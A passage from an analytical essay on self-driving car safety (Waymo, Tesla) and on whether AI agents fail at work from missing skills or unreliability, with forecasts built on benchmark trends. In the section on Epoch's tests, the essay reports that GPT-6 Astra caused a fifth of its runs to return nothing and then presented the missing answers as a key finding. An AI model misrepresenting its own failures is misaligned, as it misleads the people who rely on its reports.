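The types of crash also indicate what is left to fix. By Waymo's count, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up about half of the total. In 13 of the 15 two-car front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another driver ran into the Waymo. Better software can prevent only some of those, for example by making the car brake less abruptly.

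### Did reliability carry over to new cities?

Waymo's results by city suggest that it did.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
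| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. Of the two newest areas, Atlanta's rate is within the range of the older three, and Austin's is slightly below it. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) presents Atlanta as a test because its road layouts and traffic are different. In it, Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, comments that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions.

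Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo crashed more often than human drivers, with 3.60 crashes per million miles compared with 3.48. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the difference as 4% and warns that the sample is small. Waymo had two crashes there in just over half a million miles, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million. Waymo's later results, from nearly 40 times as many miles in the city, make it likely that the higher rate was due to chance.

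A new city might still be riskier at first. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo had 2.44 crashes per million miles in San Francisco in 2023, only a tenth below the rate for human drivers, and 1.41 in 2024. The software could have adapted to new streets, but the 2023 rate is based on about six crashes, too few to tell a real improvement from luck.

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has not shrunk as its operating domain has grown. An earlier study by Teoh and Kidd found that Google's cars, with test drivers still at the wheel, had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers. The newer figure, with no one at the wheel, is 68%. This evidence all comes from city streets where Waymo had judged its cars ready before starting service, so it doesn't show what would have happened in cities where the company held off.

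### Freeways, roadworks and floods

Waymo's first serious trouble with freeways came five months after it began carrying riders on them. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone. On April 19, five more did the same. The company's safety committee began meeting about the incidents the next day, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.

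Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled almost 3,900 cars, its sixth recall. A recall of this kind usually means a software update rather than a trip to a workshop.

In the same month, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of extreme weather, two weeks after a separate recall over flooded roads (SFist, 2026). None of the five areas in the company's safety analysis gets much snow, so that record doesn't show how safely the cars drive in winter either.

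After Waymo resumed freeway service, its cars again had problems with roadworks. Three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11. The DMV described the driving as "an imminent hazard to public safety," according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

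The bar stays in place until Waymo shows that its fix works. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV had already restricted the company after similar incidents on May 18 and that the corrections made then were not enough. Waymo itself extended the pause to the rest of the country. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that freeways had been open in five of the company's 13 operating areas, while Potter and Technopolis News count 15 areas. Rides on surface streets continued.

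Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its injury-crash rate even if that rate covered freeways. Every car runs the same software, so the five that passed the closure signs on April 19 all revealed the same fault.

These failures could count as failures of breadth or of reliability, depending on how the task is defined. The cars could drive on freeways and usually did, so on that broad task the problem was reliability. But they may have lacked the narrower skill of recognising a closed ramp, at least for some kinds of sign. Each further nine of reliability on a broad task may therefore require the software to learn many narrow skills. This is the best argument from the history of driverless cars for treating reliability as breadth on a finer scale.

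The argument is more useful to an engineer than to a forecaster. Nobody had a list of the missing skills in November 2025, and a benchmark of freeway manoeuvres would have included ramp closures only if its author had thought of them. Waymo found this gap by driving without a human driver, and found it again after a recall and an update.

### Help from a distance

When one of Waymo's driverless cars encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote worker, such as whether a lane is blocked. The worker gives advice, but the car keeps driving itself. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and is part of why the company could expand safely. An outside auditor found that the remote assistance programme follows industry practice.

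Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its robotaxis. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company, found five crashes in federal reports that happened while a remote operator was steering, three of them after Tesla began removing safety monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include no such case. The contrast is suggestive, but companies black out parts of nearly all these descriptions, and crash reports don't show how often the cars need help on trips without a crash.

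A car with remote assistance works like an agent that hands uncertain cases to a reviewer. A company can remove the driver before the software can handle every situation, as long as the car can detect when it is uncertain and wait safely for an answer. The cars that drove past the ramp-closure signs evidently didn't detect a problem, so they would not have sent a remote worker any request for help.

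Remote help is also affordable only if the car is fairly reliable. Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week. If one ride in 50 needed two minutes of help, that would take about 330 hours of work a week, or eight or nine full-time jobs. If every ride needed two minutes, it would take more than 400 full-time jobs. Even that would be far cheaper than a driver in each car, so the cost of remote help can't determine whether driverless service is profitable unless the cars need help almost constantly.

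### Cost, permission and trust

Cost, rather than unreliable software, might explain why driverless service spread slowly. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, and Sherwood News quotes Musk joking about how much Waymo's approach costs. Cost probably did limit the size of Waymo's fleet. But Waymo roughly doubled its rides, from about 250,000 a week in spring 2025 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, while still using those sensors.

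Tesla's experience is stronger evidence against cost as the main obstacle. It had cheap cars, its own factories and millions of customers' vehicles on the road, but it still kept a monitor in every robotaxi for seven months. Elias Martinez, who runs a site that tracks the performance of Tesla's software, argued that the service couldn't grow because the cars weren't safe enough without monitors (Hetzner, *‘Elon is gambling’*, 2025). In May 2026, Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas and Waymo had 577 (Bloomberg, *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s*, 2026). Tesla's low costs began to help only once it was willing to run large numbers of cars without monitors, and half a year later it had registered more than 1,000 Cybercabs.

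Waiting for permission has delayed robotaxis in California, where a company needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC. The DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to the company's filing to the CPUC. The CPUC didn't rule on the matching passenger-safety plan until its letter of August 14, 2026, nearly nine months later. Waymo dated that plan January 2026, so part of the delay was the company's own preparation.

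Waymo and Tesla both introduced driverless cars gradually in Austin, even though Texas had no permit system like California's until new rules took effect in May 2026. If regulation had been the main obstacle, the cars should have been widespread there years earlier. In California, Waymo waited 20 months after freeway approval to offer freeway rides, which also suggests that something other than permission was the obstacle. The November bar was regulation, but the DMV imposed it in response to repeated failures.

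Loss of public trust has ended whole programmes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, although a safety driver was at the wheel. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say the two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut both programmes down. Cruise was running 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona in 2023, according to *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*.

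In both cases the loss of trust followed a severe failure. Trust therefore matters mainly because losing it makes a mistake more damaging, since the company can lose its whole business on top of the damage on the road. A company facing that risk will demand more reliability than a comparison with human crash rates would require before it removes the driver. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has also said that giving up control may worry riders more at 65 mph than on slower streets, which gave the company another reason to be careful about freeways.

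### Which limit held in each period

Breadth was the limit only until about 2010, if the standard is whether a car could do most driving manoeuvres at least once. For the next ten years, the main obstacle was reliability. Some work in those years still added skills, such as recognising unusual objects, and Patel may be right that modern AI would have supplied many of them sooner. But Google's cars had already driven on freeways, bridges and city streets by 2010, and for most of the decade the company couldn't let them drive unsupervised even in a quiet suburb.

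Between 2020 and 2025, Waymo's cars were reliable enough for the streets where they worked. The delays now came from expanding where they could drive, because Waymo had to check its cars in each new area, buy more of them and get permission. The checking became faster with practice. Waymo took years to open its first few cities, then opened four in one day in 2026. For freeways, the main obstacles throughout were reliability and the difficulty of proving it.

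In 2026, different limits apply to different parts of Waymo's service. On the city streets it already serves, fleet size and the speed of approvals probably limit the service more than crashes do. On freeways, poor reliability in rare situations has stopped the service twice. Waymo has published no comparable safety record for snow, so it is unclear whether its cars lack the skills to drive in it or have the skills but lack the evidence to show it.

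Tesla also achieved breadth before driverless service, although its strategy was nearly the opposite of Waymo's. Its customers' cars could attempt most roads in the country years before the company removed the first human monitor, but its robotaxi service still started in one small part of Austin. Tesla took a little over five years to get from first use on city streets in 2020 to driverless service, while Waymo took about ten to get from its test routes to a public service. Better AI may explain the difference, but so might a lower standard for removing the driver.

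Tesla's mileage should soon allow a fairer comparison. At 230,400 miles a day, its cars cover about 7 million miles a month. Human drivers would have around ten injury crashes over that distance. A crash count far below or above ten would be informative within a month or two, if Tesla publishes the driverless miles for the same roads and dates as the crashes.

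## AI agents at work: which limit binds now

Driverless cars have a record of more than 15 years on one job. AI agents have no comparable history, because companies have used them for only a few years and on thousands of kinds of work. Giving an agent the same task several times is a quicker way to find out whether it lacks breadth or reliability. If it fails every time, it probably can't do the task, which points to missing breadth. If it succeeds on only some runs, it can do the task but lacks reliability.

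### Sorting failures by repeating the task

The test needs more runs than most studies make. After three failures in a row, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten failures lower that limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to just under 10%. A faulty answer key also makes an agent fail every time, so the tester has to check that the task is solvable before attributing the failures to the agent.

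Long tasks can mislead the tester too. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, independently. It finishes the job on about 5% of runs, so it has a 61% chance of failing ten runs in a row. After ten failures, the tester would probably conclude that the agent can't do the job, although it can do every step. Testing each step separately would reveal the mistake.

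Three sets of repeated runs allow at least a rough division of an agent's failures.

| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Average success rate | Share of failures on tasks the agent never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 19% | 90% |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks of about two hours | About 6 | About 50% | About two-thirds |
| Astra 6.2 on the office tasks of *CoworkerBench* | 3 | 68% | 41% to 58% |

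On *CoworkerBench*, Astra solved 47 of the 94 tasks on all three runs, 32 on one or two runs, and 15 on none. The 15 unsolved tasks account for 45 failed runs and the 32 mixed ones for between 32 and 64, which gives the range in the table. Because each task was run only three times, the 15 probably include some that Astra can do occasionally, so the true share of failures from missing breadth is likely lower.

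Stronger agents had a larger share of their failures on tasks they could sometimes do. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but for a leading agent doing ordinary office work, unreliability accounts for about half or more of the failures.

Games offer many more repeated runs. Epoch AI has models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game that changes each run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that at the basic difficulty, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games. GPT-6 Astra won 98%, or about 1.7 nines. At the hardest difficulty, it won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while the other models won almost none. Epoch estimates that top human players win 85%.

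Astra and Sol can win at the hardest setting, but not reliably, and the other models may not be able to win there at all. The six-month rise at the basic setting supports the view that reliability follows breadth after a short delay. But the program reports who won, and a developer can have a model practise such a game any number of times. Few office tasks have either advantage. The game also came out nearly a decade ago, and the models knew a lot about it. On the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel, Astra won 35% of games, compared with about 95% for top players.

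### Tests on real work

Epoch also tests agents on the work of its own staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account. Each got one attempt per task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. It also reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

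A second round in November had the same result with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so this index of benchmark averages did not reflect their 17-point gap in ordinary work. The result also depends heavily on the standard, since two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

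A model can meet most of the criteria and still finish none of the tasks. Suppose each task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently. It would meet all 20 on about 2% of tasks. To finish half the tasks, it would have to meet each criterion 96.6% of the time. Real criteria vary in difficulty and tend to fail together, so these figures are only a guide. But they show how, if Epoch kept the tasks and marking the same, Fable's score could rise by 17 points in a month without it finishing any more tasks.

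One attempt per task isn't enough to tell whether a model can't do a task or only does it unreliably. A model with a 20% chance of success on each of 11 tasks would fail all of them 9% of the time. Some of the mistakes look like slips that another run might avoid. For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

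Several models shared other weaknesses, which suggests a missing skill. On research tasks, the November models reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias would be poor at choosing among its own attempts, so retrying would help it little.

Epoch's zero partly reflects its choice of tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually made a good enough chart on its first attempt. If a test drops each task once models can do it, agents will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the job. A success rate of "most of the time" was enough for Epoch's staff to start using AI for chart-making, though they have automated only part of that step.

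Scores are lower still on the Remote Labor Index, a test by Scale AI, which sells data and services to AI developers, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The test consists of 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete, with the original instructions and files. According to UNU's *Beyond the hype*, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. Human judges compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the first round used 40 judges.

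Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects in late 2025 and 4.17% in mid-2026. That is an increase from six projects to ten. The best agent in mid-2026 ran Claude Opus 4.6, which is several generations behind Fable 5.2, so its score is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index at Scale AI, attributed the low score to "reliability", saying that agents can complete parts of a project but can't dependably complete the whole thing. This could explain the score, since an agent with a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake would finish a 29-hour project about 5% of the time. But an agent that could reliably complete 5% of the projects and none of the others would get the same score.

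The kinds of project that agents completed suggest that missing breadth caused more of the failures than unreliability did. Successes clustered in sound effects, logos, simple image editing, written reports and small web tools. If failures came mainly from random slips, successes would be spread over every kind of short project. The projects also require agents to work with unusual files. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes another test, APEX-Agents, in which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks and about 90% of the answers are text. An agent can do well on that test without producing a finished video or an architectural drawing.

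Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, ran its own test of agents on simple jobs. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that feedback from people raised the share of jobs the agents completed, but it took much more time and never made them reliable on every job. Feedback can fix a run that went wrong by chance, but it helps less when the agent doesn't know how to carry out the correction.

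METR's tests of November 2026 give the clearest sign that models lack breadth in research. METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models had improved on the hard-to-score tasks too.

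This difference may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. This works well when a program can mark each attempt immediately, as in mathematics and code. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where even an expert may need months to find out whether the choice was good. Owners can also use automatic marking to check an agent's work, so agents are weakest in the fields where their mistakes are hardest to catch and owners most need them to be right.

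OpenAI's researchers give agents a wide range of tasks, and the success rate varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

People normally delegate each of these tasks once, so the figures can't separate breadth from reliability task by task. Still, checking a training run is a routine, recurring job that agents plainly can do, and their 79% success rate on it is well below one nine (90%). For complex inference code, the 25% success rate could mean that agents lack the skill for most of the tasks or that they have an even chance on half of them.

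### How much companies let agents do alone

Surveys of companies show what they allow their agents to do, which tests of the agents' abilities don't measure. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments through interviews. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, that 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work, and that reliability was the biggest development problem.

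A limit of ten steps makes sense for an agent that handles single steps well. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. The limit wouldn't help an agent that lacked the skill for the work, because it would fail at the same step however often a person checked on it. The survey therefore points to reliability as the main limit on agents already in use, though teams may limit steps partly to control costs. The survey covers only teams that had built an agent, so it can't show why companies never built agents for other work. It also predates the models of 2026.

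In more recent surveys, the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether companies let agents change live software without a person's approval, with an automated evaluation as the only check. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose companies use autonomous agents said they allowed some such changes or were building systems to allow them within a year. In August, the share was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

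The surveys are weak evidence of any change over time, including a loss of trust in agents. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies that use agents, so sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and they were a separate group each month. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb points out that the fall also appears among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share in August doesn't explain it alone.

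Another result suggests that the two groups differed in ways nobody measured. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom change their software that fast. The August survey probably reached a different kind of company, which would also cast doubt on the fall in trust.

The August answers are more useful as a rough picture of one group at one time. Of all 140 respondents, 27% said their companies already let some low-risk agents make changes without human approval, while 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Some of these companies had therefore begun using agents unattended, but within narrow operating domains.

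Among respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% reported at least one failure in the past year that reached customers after the system had passed its tests. This is weak evidence of how often agents fail, because a company that released 1,000 changes a year, each with a 0.1% chance of such a failure, would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. It is better evidence that passing internal tests doesn't guarantee a system will work without failures once customers use it.

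Jason Droege, Scale AI's chief executive, gives a similar explanation for companies' caution. According to Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality*, customers told him that a product might usually work beautifully but still make huge mistakes, which put people off adopting it. The formula for required reliability predicts this caution when a rare mistake is very expensive. Droege's account is believable, but Scale AI sells the services of engineers who make AI systems dependable for particular customers, so he has a reason to emphasise reliability over the jobs that agents can't do at all.

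### Coding, where people and tests check the work

Programming looks like a counterexample to the claim that reliability limits the use of agents. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Programmers have handed over more of their output to agents, and faster, than workers in any other large field, even though the agents still make many mistakes.

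FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, gives an idea of how many. It scores each change to a program by whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would accept it. This is stricter than passing tests, because a maintainer may also reject code that works but is hard to read or build on. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

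A 49.1% success rate can be enough for supervised use if a review costs well under half of what a correct change is worth. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. The 90% figure therefore measures who wrote the code and gives almost no indication of how much of it took effect without review.

Programmers already had most of the necessary checks before agents arrived. They catch mistakes by testing new code automatically and reviewing one another's changes, and they limit the damage by releasing updates to a few users first and restoring the old version if something breaks. An accountant who sends a wrong payment or a lawyer who files the wrong document has no command that undoes the mistake. Breadth is enough for wide use where people supply the reliability, so the wide use of AI in programming fits the claim that a lack of reliability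 holds back unattended use elsewhere.

The remaining work can then become the limit. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A simple model shows how the two figures could fit together. Suppose writing code makes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times as fast. Releases then increase by a factor of

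1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

A factor of 1.3 corresponds to an s of about 36%. If that were right, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because someone would still have to decide what to build, review it, test it with users and fix any problems.

The calculation uses the top of the range for coding activity, so the real share could be different. Some of the extra code may have been rework or changes that nobody accepted, and if so, poor reliability would explain some of the gap. The study's totals don't separate discarded code from good code that was waiting for review. Either way, a forecaster who took the 180% as a measure of finished software would have been far too optimistic.

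### Why one missing task keeps a person employed

An agent needs to be reliable only at a single task to do that task unattended, but it also needs breadth to do a whole job without a person, because a job combines many tasks and its result depends on all of them.

Michael Kremer put this into a formula in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, a product takes n tasks, and the quality q of each one, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of the whole:

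value = (value if everything goes right) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the value of a job is the product of the quality of its tasks, it depends on both reliability and breadth. An agent that does all 20 tasks in a job at a quality of 0.99 each delivers 82% of the full value. A gap in breadth has a larger effect, since an agent that can't do one of the tasks delivers nothing, even if it does the other 19 perfectly.

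Small gaps in breadth affect a large share of jobs. If an agent can do 95% of all tasks and its gaps fall at random, it can do every task in only 36% of jobs with 20 tasks. At 99%, the figure is 82%. In reality, gaps cluster in certain jobs. An agent with no body, for example, can't do many of a plumber's tasks but can do most of a translator's. Because of this clustering, more jobs would have no gaps than this calculation suggests, and the rest would have many.

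A related family of models treats tasks as weak links, which hold back output even when nothing has failed. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Charles Jones, 2011) uses this idea. In a common version, output is an average that gives the most weight to the slowest tasks. For a job with ten equally important tasks done one after another, the right average is the harmonic mean. If AI makes nine of the tasks 100 times as fast and a person does the tenth at the old speed, output rises about ninefold. It can never rise more than tenfold, however fast the nine become. If nobody does the tenth task, output is zero.

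Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), extend Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better, so pay can rise. They also show that a company may have to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable. Adoption can therefore jump even when the machines improve gradually.

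A task that the agent can't do also raises the reliability it needs on other tasks before a company stops reviewing them. Suppose a company has to keep a clerk because the agent can't negotiate with suppliers over disputed invoices. The clerk is already there and knows the suppliers, so reviewing the agent's other payments costs less. Cheaper reviews mean the agent needs a higher success rate before the company saves money by ending them. A gap in breadth can therefore delay unattended use of the agent on tasks it does well.

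As of spring 2026, every major sector would lose all its output if its people stopped working, according to Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). This has always been true. Tractors and harvesters do most of the physical work of farming, for example, but nothing would grow if nobody operated them. Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines could just manage to produce some output without people.

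AI research shows the same pattern at a more advanced stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. METR's staff got no useful work from agents on a similar kind of judgement, so these decisions may be a gap in breadth. OpenAI also wants people to stay in control of the research, so it has reason to leave these decisions to them however good its agents become.

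### Slow organisations as the alternative explanation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, gave a broader explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build on those methods, and the slower process of people adopting the products and reorganising their work. In their view, this last process sets the pace and takes decades.

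Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came some 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines, with power wherever they needed it. The motors had worked dependably long before that. If AI follows the same course, companies could need years to change their procedures, train their staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, even after agents become perfectly reliable.

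Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that adoption can look faster than it is. A 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI. But most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

For the kind of work tested, the limit lies in the agents rather than in organisational delay. Epoch's agents needed no manager's permission, retraining programme or new contract, and they still failed every task. The freelance projects had even fewer obstacles, because each came with complete instructions and was judged only on whether the client would accept the result.

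AI companies provide another test of whether slow organisations are the main obstacle everywhere. Their staff understand the models, want to automate their own work and can afford to try. Top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. Organisational slowness should barely hold these companies back. Yet OpenAI's agents still fail at most complex inference coding, and people still direct the research.

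Programming has changed quickly, which is also evidence against a delay of decades as a general rule. A company can adopt a coding agent without rebuilding anything, since the agent submits its changes through the same process as a human colleague. But programming is a favourable case, and software releases have risen modestly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect when one step speeds up and the organisation around it stays the same.

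Their explanation is strongest where an AI system has proved dependable at a task but people still don't use it on its own. British law, for example, doesn't let even accurate software sign off chest X-rays alone. Similar cases surely exist in ordinary offices, where an agent may lack access to a database or a company may have nobody with authority to approve its use. Surveys such as VentureBeat's don't record the success rates of agents that companies hold back, so nobody can say how common these cases are.

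Much organisational caution is also a response to unreliable agents. Companies write approval rules, keep audit trails and argue over liability because they expect mistakes. If mistakes became rare enough, some of those rules would lose their purpose, though removing them might take years. Part of the organisational delay therefore starts only after someone has proved the agent reliable. This adds time to a forecast based on reliability, and even more to one based on breadth.

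The limit therefore depends on the work. Agents seem mainly to lack breadth on long, open-ended projects and research judgement, although too few studies repeat the same task to be sure. Reliability is the main limit on unattended use for short, routine tasks that agents can already do, such as checking a training run or rearranging a schedule. In programming, where other people and programs check the agents' work, the limit on finished products has begun to shift to the human work around the code.

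## Forecasts from one trend and from two

To forecast unattended use, a forecaster needs two numbers for each task: the agent's success rate, p, and the required reliability, r. A task is open to unattended use once p exceeds r, so at any date

share of tasks open = (number of tasks with p > r) / (number of tasks)

A forecast from breadth alone in effect gives every task the same low r, such as 50%. A more cautious forecaster might demand 99.9% for every task, but both approaches get some tasks badly wrong.

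Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is two hours today, its hazard rate is constant, and its horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The last three columns give the months until the agent reaches each success rate.

| Task | Time a person needs | Required reliability | 50% | Its own requirement | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a program that automatic tests check | 4 hours | 20% | 4 | Now | 38 |
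| Summarise a long document for a colleague | 2 hours | 71% | Now | 4 | 34 |
| Settle a complaint with a refund of up to $50 | 30 minutes | 92% | Now | 4 | 27 |
| Prepare a tax return | 8 hours | 99% | 7 | 29 | 41 |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | 15 minutes | 99.98% | Now | 32 | 23 |

The programming task needs only 20%, as in the $4 review example, because the tests reject bad attempts before those attempts do any harm.

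Under the 50% rule, all five tasks are forecast to be open within eight months, but only three actually are by then. The tax return and the invoice take about two years longer because mistakes on them are expensive. Under the 99.9% rule, no task is forecast to open for almost two years, although the company could let the agent do the programming task unsupervised today. The invoice is the first task to open under this rule, at a point when the agent still makes five times as many mistakes on it as the company can accept.

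Owners can change these dates. If the company caps the agent's payments at $50, the reliability required for the invoice drops from 99.98% to 92%, and the agent can start within about a week instead of in 32 months. Cheaper reviews make the dates later.

Proving that an agent is reliable adds more time. A small accounting firm that prepares 100 tax returns a year would need three years to collect the 300 error-free returns that demonstrate 99% reliability, unless it can test the agent on past returns.

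### How long each nine takes

The dates for the costly tasks, the invoice and the tax return, depend mostly on how fast the agent gains nines of reliability, each of which is a tenfold cut in failures. If the success curve keeps its shape and the hazard rate is constant, each nine takes a tenfold increase in the horizon, which is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current pace. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, it takes a 46-fold increase, which is 5.5 doublings, or 20 months. Switching from the constant hazard rate to the Weibull curve moves the invoice in the table from 32 months to 60 and the tax return from 29 to 44, while the other three tasks still open within a year.

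| Months per nine | Constant hazard | Logistic curve | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons double every 3.6 months | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Horizons double every 7 months, as in METR's original data | 23 | 32 | 39 |

Each column has a fixed time per nine, so METR's single trend produces the pattern Karpathy called a march of nines. The two views differ on speed. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla works out to 20 to 30 months per nine, and Waymo took about three years per nine between its first test routes and its public service. The current pace for agents is faster than either, unless the 3.6-month figure reflects a temporary burst. Karpathy also measured nines in work rather than time, so his would come faster as developers put in more work.

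All these figures assume that horizons keep growing at the present rate, that the curve keeps its shape, that no minimum error rate stops the improvement, and that progress on METR's software tasks carries over to the task in question. The assumption about shape is the weakest at high success rates. METR measures the range from 50% to 80%, and the distance from 80% to 99.9% is nearly five times as large when counted in doublings, so most of the forecast lies beyond the data.

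The steady trend has continued within the measured range. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May 2026. It doubled about every 3.9 months, though METR changed some of its tasks in between.

Errors in the human times matter less than the shape of the hazard curve. The largest error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would move every date by about four months, while the choice between the two hazard curves moves a date by eight months for every nine of reliability. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

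Naam disputes the assumption that progress carries over to real work. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If so, nines of reliability on that kind of work will take longer than 12 to 20 months. However, staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even if success on any given task was rising fast.

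### The AI Futures Project

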